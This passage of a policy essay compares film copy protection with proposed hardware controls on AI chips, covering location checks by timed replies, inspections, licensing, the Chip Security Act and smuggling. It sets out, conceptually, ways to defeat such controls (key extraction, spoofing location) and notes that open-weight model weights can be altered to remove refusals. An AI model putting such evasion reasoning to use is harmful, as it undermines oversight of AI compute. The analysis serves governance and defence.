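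A little arithmetic shows what revocation can achieve in such a race. Suppose attackers need *a* days after each revocation to publish a new key, and the issuer then needs *r* days to revoke it. The newest discs are safe for this fraction of the time:

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

If *a* is 30 days and *r* is 90, that is a quarter of the time. An attacker with a spare key reduces *a* to zero. Discs from each safe period also become copyable when the next key appears, because the studio made them before that key was revoked. Revocation therefore delays copying, which may still be worthwhile if a film earns much of its money soon after release.

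The issuer also has to know which key has leaked, and may do better not to revoke it. CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes a hypothetical attacker who keeps a player's key secret and uses it to release the keys of a few films each week. If the issuer revokes the player's key, the attacker has no further reason to hide it and publishes it, making every disc issued up to then copyable. Most of those older films stay protected if the issuer leaves the key alone. An attacker who understands this can release film keys just slowly enough to avoid provoking a revocation.

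Revocation works better when the issuer keeps supplying new content. Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, argued that similar schemes work quite well for satellite television. A broadcaster that cuts off a pirate's decoder loses only what it has already transmitted, and it can send honest subscribers new cards. A studio cannot change the discs it has already sold, and each one contains the entire film.

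### HDCP: losing the key that makes the other keys

HDCP encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television to prevent recording there. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* set out the first version in February 2000. Every device has a public key and a private key. A central authority calculates the private key from the public one with a master key that only it should know. Two devices exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both calculate the same number, which they use to encrypt the video.

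A simplified version shows how this works and why it was dangerous. Suppose the master key is 7 and each device's private key is its public key multiplied by 7. A player with public key 3 then has private key 21, and a television with public key 5 has private key 35. The player calculates 21 × 5 and the television calculates 35 × 3, so both get 105. But anyone who extracts the player's private key can divide it by the public key, 3, to get the master key.

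Real HDCP keys are lists of 40 numbers, so a single device does not reveal the master key. In 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that the keys of about 40 devices would reveal it. The designers had told the researchers that the circuit had to fit into fewer than 10,000 gates, the basic switching elements of a chip. The researchers found a conventional public-key circuit, but it needed 18,000. To save money, the designers had invented their own scheme, which the researchers recommended abandoning. Five years later, CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the warning had changed the industry's plans.

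In September 2010, more than ten years after the specification appeared, somebody posted the master key online. Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine, but Silicon UK reported that the company was still investigating how anyone had obtained it. Someone may have calculated it from extracted device keys, as Crosby and colleagues had predicted, or an insider may have leaked it. So the case does not clearly show that hardware failed against its holder.

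Revoking keys could not undo the leak of HDCP's master key, because anyone with the master key could make a valid new key that was not on HDCP's list of revoked keys. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter" as far as security was concerned.

Intel relied instead on the difficulty of using the key. It told Dark Reading (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*) that it did not believe software alone could exploit the leak, and that it would consider legal action against any unauthorised device. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, also noted that anyone could download DeCSS to copy DVDs, whereas an HDCP pirate would probably need a black-market circuit board. The leaked key was free, but each pirate would probably still have to pay for hardware. This protected the cable better than the film, because a single owner of such a board could still record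 a film and share it.

The replacement, HDCP 2, used standard encryption and let the authority revoke devices' certificates. But Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) found a flaw that let an attacker recover the secret shared by two devices. The authority's revised specification appeared to solve the problem "at least in new devices". Televisions already in homes would stay vulnerable unless their makers could update them.

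### Where the argument applies

The case against copy protection depends on two facts about films. The customer is allowed to watch the film, so the player must be able to decrypt it for him. A film is also information, so once one person breaks the protection, everyone else can use the unprotected copy. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods that reach thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people, and excluded military secrets.

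They also thought it easier to stop a program from running on an unlicensed machine than to stop people from copying a film. Protecting the use of a device only requires code that resists alteration, while protecting information also requires hiding a secret. They noted, however, that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system anyone had deployed, so even the easier task may fail.

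A nuclear weapon's lock controls the use of that weapon, so a thief who opens one bomb has nothing he can send to someone who has no bomb. The issuer never intends the thief to use the weapon, so the code can come from outside and the weapon need not contain it in readable form. The darknet argument therefore gives little reason to expect a nuclear lock to fail. Anderson and Kuhn's warning about unsupervised access still applies. A thief who worked out a bypass could share the method, but the next thief would still have to steal a weapon.

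A lock on an AI chip restricts the use of a device, as do locks on game consoles and Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. Unlocking one chip does not add computing power to any other. But the unlocking method may be information, such as a program or a leaked key that approves software for every chip, and could then spread as DeCSS did. The results of the computation can also spread, because a group that unlocks enough chips to train one dangerous model can copy that model as easily as a film.

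Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, has no key to extract. The file is already readable, and he can alter the numbers that produce the model's refusals. He still needs hardware to run the model, but if he publishes the altered version, nobody else has to repeat the work. The darknet argument therefore applies to model weights almost as strongly as it does to films. The developer can release a safer model later, just as a studio can press new discs, but the old file will still work.

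## The case for making misuse costly and visible

Anyone with pliers can cut the wire seal on an electricity meter. The seal still deters most customers because the next meter reader will notice the cut, and the company can then bill or prosecute the customer. A control on an AI chip could work the same way, without stopping every holder, if evasion is so expensive, or discovery so likely, that most holders do better by complying.

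Someone who wants to train a large AI model has to unlock thousands of chips and keep them running in a building, which adds to the expense and gives inspectors something to find. Copy protection for films cannot work this way, because a single success is enough to supply everyone with the film.

### When breaking a control pays

Suppose a holder has *N* locked chips and would gain *v* from unlocking each one. Finding a method costs *F* once, and applying it costs *u* per chip. The issuer has a chance *p* of discovering each unlocked chip, and the holder then loses *L*, perhaps through a fine or the seizure of hardware. Breaking the control pays only if

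*F*/*N* + *u* + *pL* < *v*

As an illustration, suppose *F* is $50 million, *N* is 10,000, *u* is $2,000 and *v* is $20,000. The one-off cost is $5,000 per chip, so if nobody is checking, the holder spends $7,000 per chip to gain $20,000. If the issuer has a 30 percent chance of discovering each unlocked chip, and each discovery costs the holder $50,000, the expected loss is $15,000 per chip. That raises the total to $22,000, and the holder would lose an average of $2,000 per chip. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

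| Situation | *F*/*N* | *u* | *pL* | Total per chip | Does breaking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, no detection | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $7,000 | Yes |
| Lock and detection | $5,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 | No |
| Detection, no lock | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Holder develops a class break | $5,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| Someone else publishes a class break | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
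| State beyond punishment | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $7,000 | Yes |

In this example, neither the lock nor the inspections alone would deter the holder, but with the lock in place, any chance of discovery above 26 percent would. A mediocre lock can therefore be worth having if there are also inspections, even if they miss most offenders.

A class break upsets this balance because *u* falls to almost zero once the holder has turned the method into a program. If a stranger publishes the program, the holder doesn't have to pay for the research either. The lock then adds nothing to deterrence, and the issuer would need a chance of discovery above 40 percent to deter the holder. This is a good reason to prefer designs that force an attacker to open every chip separately, even if a skilled attacker can open any one of them.

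The one-off cost mostly deters small holders. With the same figures and no detection, a holder would need about 2,800 chips to recover $50 million. For a company with 100,000 chips, the research would cost only $500 per chip, so deterring that company would depend almost entirely on *u* and the risk of discovery.

The risk of discovery adds nothing to the holder's expected cost when nobody can punish the holder. A state that ignores fines and seizes the chips pays only the $7,000. It may also value each chip at far more than $20,000 if it cannot get one any other way. But a state that still buys chips from the issuer can lose its next shipment, and one that has signed a treaty can lose the other side's compliance. Whether *L* is zero therefore depends on what else the state wants from the issuer.

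In practice, the hardest part is estimating the inputs. An issuer can estimate *F* and *u* by paying experts to attack the chip, but *p* depends partly on how many violations the issuer has missed. The calculation also assumes that the holder weighs costs against gains, but a group that wants the chips for a single attack may not care what happens to it afterwards.

### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property a chip either has or lacks, and divides adversaries into three tiers. The standard a control must meet depends on the tier.

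| Adversary | Likely methods | What the control has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company avoiding licence fees or reporting rules | Changing the chip's built-in software, disguising what the chip is computing, exploiting errors in the licence check | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state group in a permissive country | The same, plus tools anyone can buy for measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
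| State with a specialised semiconductor laboratory | The same, plus opening, probing and rewiring chips, or planting a backdoor during production | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks that existing techniques could, in principle, deal with companies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature. But Ansari cites a warning from the research organisation RAND that Nvidia designed these features for cloud services, where customers share machines, and that they do not protect the chip from physical attack. Cloud operators usually want the protection to work, but a smuggler wants to defeat it, and how well a chip resists someone who can open it is a separate question.

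Ansari expects non-state groups to attack selected chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. Cheap commercial tools have reduced the fixed cost, *F*, for these groups, but the cost per chip, *u*, is still high. A state can afford almost any *F*, but it also has to pay *u* for each of thousands of chips, unless it planted a backdoor at the factory.

The tiers rank adversaries by their means, which determine how much an attack costs them. They are less useful for judging whether an adversary minds getting caught. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) comes closer to addressing this by distinguishing minimally adversarial, covertly adversarial and openly adversarial settings. A state that has signed an agreement on AI may tamper with its chips in secret, whereas a state under an embargo may do so openly. The same laboratory could do the work in both cases, but evidence of tampering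 would matter only in the first.

### Leaving evidence for inspectors

Ansari's standard for states is "tamper-evident assurance", modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons by keeping accounts of declared material, visiting sites, monitoring them remotely, taking environmental samples and studying satellite images. It tries to make sure that diversion leaves a trace, but it cannot shut down a country's reactor remotely.

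A registry would account for chips by recording each one's serial number and location, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against it. They might find a broken seal, a chip whose cross-section shows that someone has altered its circuits, or an empty slot where the registry lists a chip. Satellites could also help, because large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, but neither sign distinguishes AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling.

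Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors pick *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a holder has altered 500 of 10,000 chips, the altered fraction is *f* = 0.05, and checking 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing him. Large numbers hurt the film studios, but here they help the issuer, because one damaged seal may be enough to expose the whole operation.

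The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the sample, the holder has no time to replace the altered chips, and a skilled attacker cannot repair the seal. If a smuggled chip is in a country that refuses to admit inspectors, they cannot check whether its seals are broken.

Inspectors may also arrive too late. If they come once a year and a training run takes three months, the holder may have finished and copied the model by then. An electricity company that discovers tampering late can still recover the unpaid bill, but nobody can recover every copy of a model. Ansari acknowledges that physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

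### From tamper-evident to tamper-proof

CNAS proposes introducing controls in stages. Chipmakers could begin with a software update that gives exported chips an early form of renewable operating licence. CNAS suggests this as an extra precaution for shipments that governments already plan to allow to places where diversion is likely. Updating software is quick, but a control that exists mainly in software is the most exposed to a class break, in which one exploit works against every chip of the same type.

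The next stage would make chips tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. A hardened security module on each chip would then check that the software was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the chip would not run.

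CNAS recommends basing export limits on how secure a chip is, so that better-protected chips could go to riskier destinations. It also wants the government to pay outsiders for finding flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips. Unlike the secret tests of nuclear locks, a public prize would let people outside government see how well the chips resist attack.

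CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites an estimate that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would therefore not cover most of the relevant chips until some time between 2032 and 2034. Anyone who needs a control before then has to use inspections, software, or features that chips already have. This is one reason for the current interest in checking where chips are.

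### How many chips are going astray

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up.

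The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much remains hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times the known amount if 90 percent is.

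The supply chain for AI chips makes diversion easier. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad but manufacture them in other countries, where American police and customs cannot easily intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

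Smugglers currently have few technical controls to defeat, because an advanced chip works just as well after it is smuggled. In the sum, *F* and *u* are therefore close to zero, and only the risk of discovery deters smuggling. American enforcement officials look for diversion using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional checks abroad. Location verification would give them another source of leads.

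### Timing a chip's replies

A method that relies on the speed of light is a more promising way to locate a chip than self-reported coordinates or satellite positioning. The holder could change the coordinates a chip reports, and can feed false signals to a satellite receiver.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. The random number prevents the holder from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip's key produced it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server in kilometres is therefore at most

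200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply over fibre 8 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even a perfectly straight radio link, at the full speed of light, would take more than 17. Replies to several servers narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

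CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' objection that a holder could fool location checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. This objection is serious for methods that rely on a network address, but less so for timed replies, because extra delay can only make a chip look further away. For example, it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear closer to Singapore.

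Delay still makes the result less useful, because networks are often slow and cables do not run in straight lines. If the server accepted any reply within 30 milliseconds to avoid accusing honest users, a chip in Shenzhen with an unusually direct connection might pass. If the limit were 8 milliseconds, some chips that really were in Singapore would fail when the network was slow. The operator can reduce this problem by repeating the test and placing servers closer to the chips.

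A more dangerous attack is to extract the chip's private key, the weak point in this and other forms of attestation. The holder could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore and run the real chip in Shenzhen. The computer would answer promptly, so the check would wrongly place the chip near Singapore. Giving every chip its own key at least forces the smuggler to repeat the extraction for each chip, which keeps *u* high.

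### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET concluded that the government could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expected the system to help enforcement by producing leads and imposing costs on smugglers, but warned of "significant shortcomings" that it thought had received too little attention.

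CSET considered inspections in person, by video and by mail, as well as inventory software and several ways of locating a chip remotely. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

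The servers themselves are fairly cheap. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. By comparison, CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million. Besides the servers, companies would have to pay for audits, staff and procedures for handling incidents.

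The system's accuracy is also limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET put it at about 20 miles at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a small error in timing the chip's own calculations matters. An accuracy of 20 miles is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in the data centre where it belongs or in a warehouse across town awaiting shipment.

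A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia does not have to smuggle chips, and every chip it uses will pass the location check.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security and large operators rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a country has imported a million chips, and smugglers have taken 20,000 of them and disconnected them. If 5 percent of the other 980,000 are also silent, for innocent reasons, investigators face 69,000 silent chips, of which only 29 percent were smuggled. That is a much shorter list to check than the full million, but a chip's silence doesn't prove that anyone has done anything wrong.

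This is why CSET wants physical inspections to follow up the leads. Timed replies can narrow the search, and an inspector can then find out whether a chip that does not reply is in storage or gone. If it is gone, the inspector still may not know where it went, but the last company responsible for it will have to explain its absence.

CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or an independent organisation. CSET also recommends that an independent organisation certified by the bureau run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker might otherwise have to investigate customers whose orders it wants to keep. CSET would initially let companies choose their own methods, and make particular ones compulsory only after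 a trial period.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling this would deter was unknowable. Location verification raises both *u* and *p*, but nobody knows by how much, and smugglers may simply charge their customers more.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate bill the same month. According to CSIS, the original text required location verification within 180 days. The government would then study stronger measures, such as protection against tampering or a way to slow down a chip, and could make them compulsory within two years. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

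Critics thought the first deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip take two or three years. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year. It also lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms, including timed replies and audits at the customer's site. The mechanism has to show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has diverted a chip, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

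*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that this text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A holder who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. The calculation in which 60 random checks had a 95 percent chance of exposing tampering would then not apply. The Commerce Department could still fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

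The act is mainly about making diversion visible. CSIS notes that the original bill avoided any suggestion of a compulsory kill switch, so a chip that failed the location test would keep working. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the act's sponsors, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. That would make a smuggled chip useless until somebody broke the lock, but it would also raise the objections to giving a government power over other people's machines.

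In July 2026, members of Congress moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the full defence bill was due within days. The act was not yet law at that point, but its chances were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

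The other two measures deal with some of the gaps in location verification. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The other would restrict sales of chipmaking machinery. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it may not lead to timed replies. CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough to qualify, and a law that accepted them might barely raise the chance of discovery.

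### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's own representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

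Foster also said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is a sponsor's recollection of private conversations, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But he is technically well qualified, having worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that they agreed with him that the technology was readily available. The trade association represents companies that would have to pay for the tracking.

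Some public evidence supports Foster's position. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Trade associations replied by calling for the technology to be validated at a global scale first. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. A trial in a few countries would be a reasonable answer to both sides, and CSET's proposed testing period would do much the same.

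Nvidia then weakened the association's case by announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Nvidia describing the requirement as a way to help combat smuggling and diversion. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses operating data and communication delays to judge whether they are in authorised places. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

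It is now fairly clear that chips can report their location, but not whether the report would be reliable if the holder tried to falsify it. A cloud company that installs Nvidia's software to protect its supply of chips is a fairly cooperative holder, so even 100,000 chips held by such companies provide little evidence of what a smuggler could do. CSIS also points out that the original bill did not specify how to respond if an attacker compromised the protected part of the chip that signs the reports.

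CNAS's idea of a public prize could help settle this. The government could offer a reward to anyone who makes a chip in one country pass as a chip in another, and a larger one to anyone who can do it cheaply for a thousand chips. The first prize would give an estimate of *F* and the second an estimate of *u*. An issuer needs both figures to judge how often inspectors have to visit.

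## The case against building such controls into chips

A remote off-switch in a chip may also let an attacker turn it off. Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, puts this danger first, calling remote off-switches and hidden access to chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres.

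Other opponents worry more about who would have legitimate authority over the controls, what the chips would reveal about their owners' work, and whether customers would buy from other suppliers. Making the controls harder to bypass would not address any of these objections.

### A switch that an attacker could seize

Nvidia argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure, whereas a secure system has several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot bring it down. It cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the backdoor also undermined users' confidence.

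The Clipper chip is a better argument against backdoors, which expose the owner's secrets, than against off-switches, which can stop his work without revealing anything about it. The danger of an off-switch depends on its design. If a chip stops when it receives a signed command, someone who steals the signing key can shut down every chip that accepts that key. If the chip instead needs a current licence to run, the thief can issue licences to smugglers, but he cannot stop an honest customer's chip before its licence expires.

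To cause an outage under a licence scheme, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out. Long licences give customers time to deal with such an attack, but they also help smugglers. With a 90-day licence, a customer could keep operating through several weeks of disruption, but a smuggler could also complete most of a three-month training run.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or stops. The owner can predict when this will happen, and the chip does not have to accept a shutdown command from the internet. CNAS adds that regular renewals would make customers install security updates.

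Limiting the controls' scope would also reduce the danger. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process. But data-centre chips do important work too, and any licence scheme makes them depend on an issuer that might make a mistake or suffer a cyberattack. Nvidia's objection is therefore still a good argument against compulsory off-switches. It is much weaker against a chip that only signs a number to show roughly where it is, although critics cited by CSIS warn that any connection for "calling home" gives attackers something to exploit.

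### A switch in another country's hands

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. If that is true, an American proposal was enough to put a chip under suspicion before anyone had built the control.

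It is hard to tell how much this suspicion cost Nvidia, because American delays and Chinese industrial policy could both have reduced sales even if nobody had feared a backdoor. In August 2025, President Trump announced that the company could sell the H20 in China if it gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. The Information later reported that Nvidia had sold none under the deal because Washington had not published the necessary regulation. Trump then approved sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share, but The Information wrote that Beijing might stop Chinese companies from buying it.

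China also has a commercial reason to cast doubt on American chips, since it wants to promote its own. But even without that motive, a government could object to a foreign power being able to stop its computers. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, and notes that even Petrie and colleagues, who designed an elaborate system of chip controls, expected states to see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of sovereignty.

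Petrie and colleagues recommend publishing the design of the security hardware so that outsiders can check it for hidden functions. A buyer would still need evidence that the factory had followed the published design, because someone could add a backdoor during manufacture. Publishing the design also cannot reassure a buyer who is worried about a publicly known off-switch.

Sharing authority over the switch addresses the political objection more directly. Suppose five governments each hold a key and any three can sign a licence. If a thief has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12 percent. The risk would be higher if the governments stored their keys with the same flawed software.

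The choice of rule matters as much as the number of governments, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| One government signs licences | That government | That government |
| All five must sign a licence | Any one government | All five together |
| Three of five must sign a licence | Any three governments | Any three governments |
| All five must sign a shutdown command | All five together | Any one government |

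If a licence to run the chips needs every government's signature, any one government can disable them by refusing to sign. If a shutdown command needs every signature, a government that breaks the agreement can protect its own chips the same way. A majority rule avoids both problems, but a country that expects to be outvoted may refuse to buy the chips, and countries outside the group have no vote.

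Shared control over training runs is the best available reply to the sovereignty objection, but according to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype. Its advocates also have to decide who gets a key and what happens when one of the governments doesn't answer.

### What monitoring reveals

AI companies keep their training methods, data and model weights secret, and a regulator who checks what a chip is computing may learn something about all three. Even coarse measurements, such as power use and network traffic, can reveal what a customer is doing. Ansari cites research in which software used such signs to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The customers were not trying to disguise their work, so the software might miss a smuggler's training while detecting an honest company's.

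Advocates reply that the hardware could confirm a narrow fact and reveal nothing else. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* presents this as a way to avoid choosing between leaving AI unsupervised and supervising it intrusively. For example, a chip might certify that a training run stayed below a legal limit without disclosing the data or the model. CNAS similarly argues that a location check based on a timed reply can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position or anything about its use.

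A single location check reveals little, but thousands of checks over several months let whoever runs the servers see when new chips come online in a region and when they stop responding. Combined with a registry of owners, these records could show a rival or a foreign intelligence service which company is expanding. The issuer can limit the harm by deleting old records and having an independent operator run the servers, but the customer has to trust the issuer to do so.

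Checking how a chip is used is harder to reconcile with privacy. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. He also warns that officials could abuse central control over computing power, or that large AI companies could use it against smaller competitors and academic researchers. Limiting what a chip reports does not determine who gets permission to use it.

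A narrow control may also be broadened later. In August 2025, Nvidia distinguished kill switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user". When its Fleet Intelligence software appeared that December, customers had to opt in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Less than a year later, Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits.

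The software still only reports, so Nvidia has not abandoned its opposition to kill switches. But the software is no longer optional for these customers, and Congress may go further. Newsroom America reports that Representative Foster now intends to introduce his bill against unlicensed chips in 2027. A buyer who accepts location checks today therefore has some reason to fear an off-switch later, whatever current law says.

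### Buyers who go elsewhere

A customer who dislikes the controls may buy chips without them. CSIS warns that suppliers in Europe and Israel could market their products as politically neutral, as European and Asian companies did with alternatives to the Clipper chip. It also points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worry about American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced those governments, so their example is only a rough guide to how chip buyers would behave.

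How much misuse a control prevents depends on how widely it is accepted. Suppose, using invented figures, that chips with a control provide 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the control prevents 90 percent of misuse on them. If misuse is spread evenly, the control prevents 72 percent of it worldwide. If half of that computing power moves to uncontrolled chips, the figure falls to 36 percent. A weaker control that prevents 60 percent of misuse on the original chips but drives nobody away would prevent 48 percent worldwide. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because people who plan to misuse chips have the strongest reason to switch.

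CNAS replies that existing export controls already drive customers away. Officials cannot tell who has a chip after export, so they restrict whole categories of sales, which encourages foreign companies to remove American parts from their supply chains. Chips whose location could be verified might allow narrower restrictions. Buyers who would otherwise get no American chips may accept a location check, but those who can already get unrestricted chips have less reason to.

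For now, few buyers can easily do without American chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans because advanced chips are scarce. China is also pushing harder for self-reliance. According to a Heritage Foundation commentary summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*, the Chinese government eventually wants Nvidia out of its market but needs the chips today.

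Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in that prediction, but the economic reasoning is sound. Ansari cites a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules similarly backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while very lax ones allow persistent evasion.

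The objection grows stronger with time. Secure hardware may not be in most relevant chips until the early 2030s, and by then China or another producer may offer a good substitute. Software location checks could be ready sooner, while buyers still have few alternatives.

### Heim's question: why hardware?

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, takes a more moderate position. He considers computing power an important means of governing AI, but he wants advocates of hardware controls to explain what the hardware adds over ordinary software or firmware (the software built into a device). He also warns against deploying the controls prematurely.

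How much special hardware adds depends on who holds the chip. A cloud company that wants to keep its supply of chips will usually leave monitoring software in place, so special hardware makes little difference. A smuggler who controls the machine can delete ordinary software, and a chip that runs only unaltered firmware makes this harder. If the smuggler can also open the chip and extract its keys, the hardware needs physical protection as well. Hardware is most useful against people who would tamper with software but cannot cheaply attack the chip.

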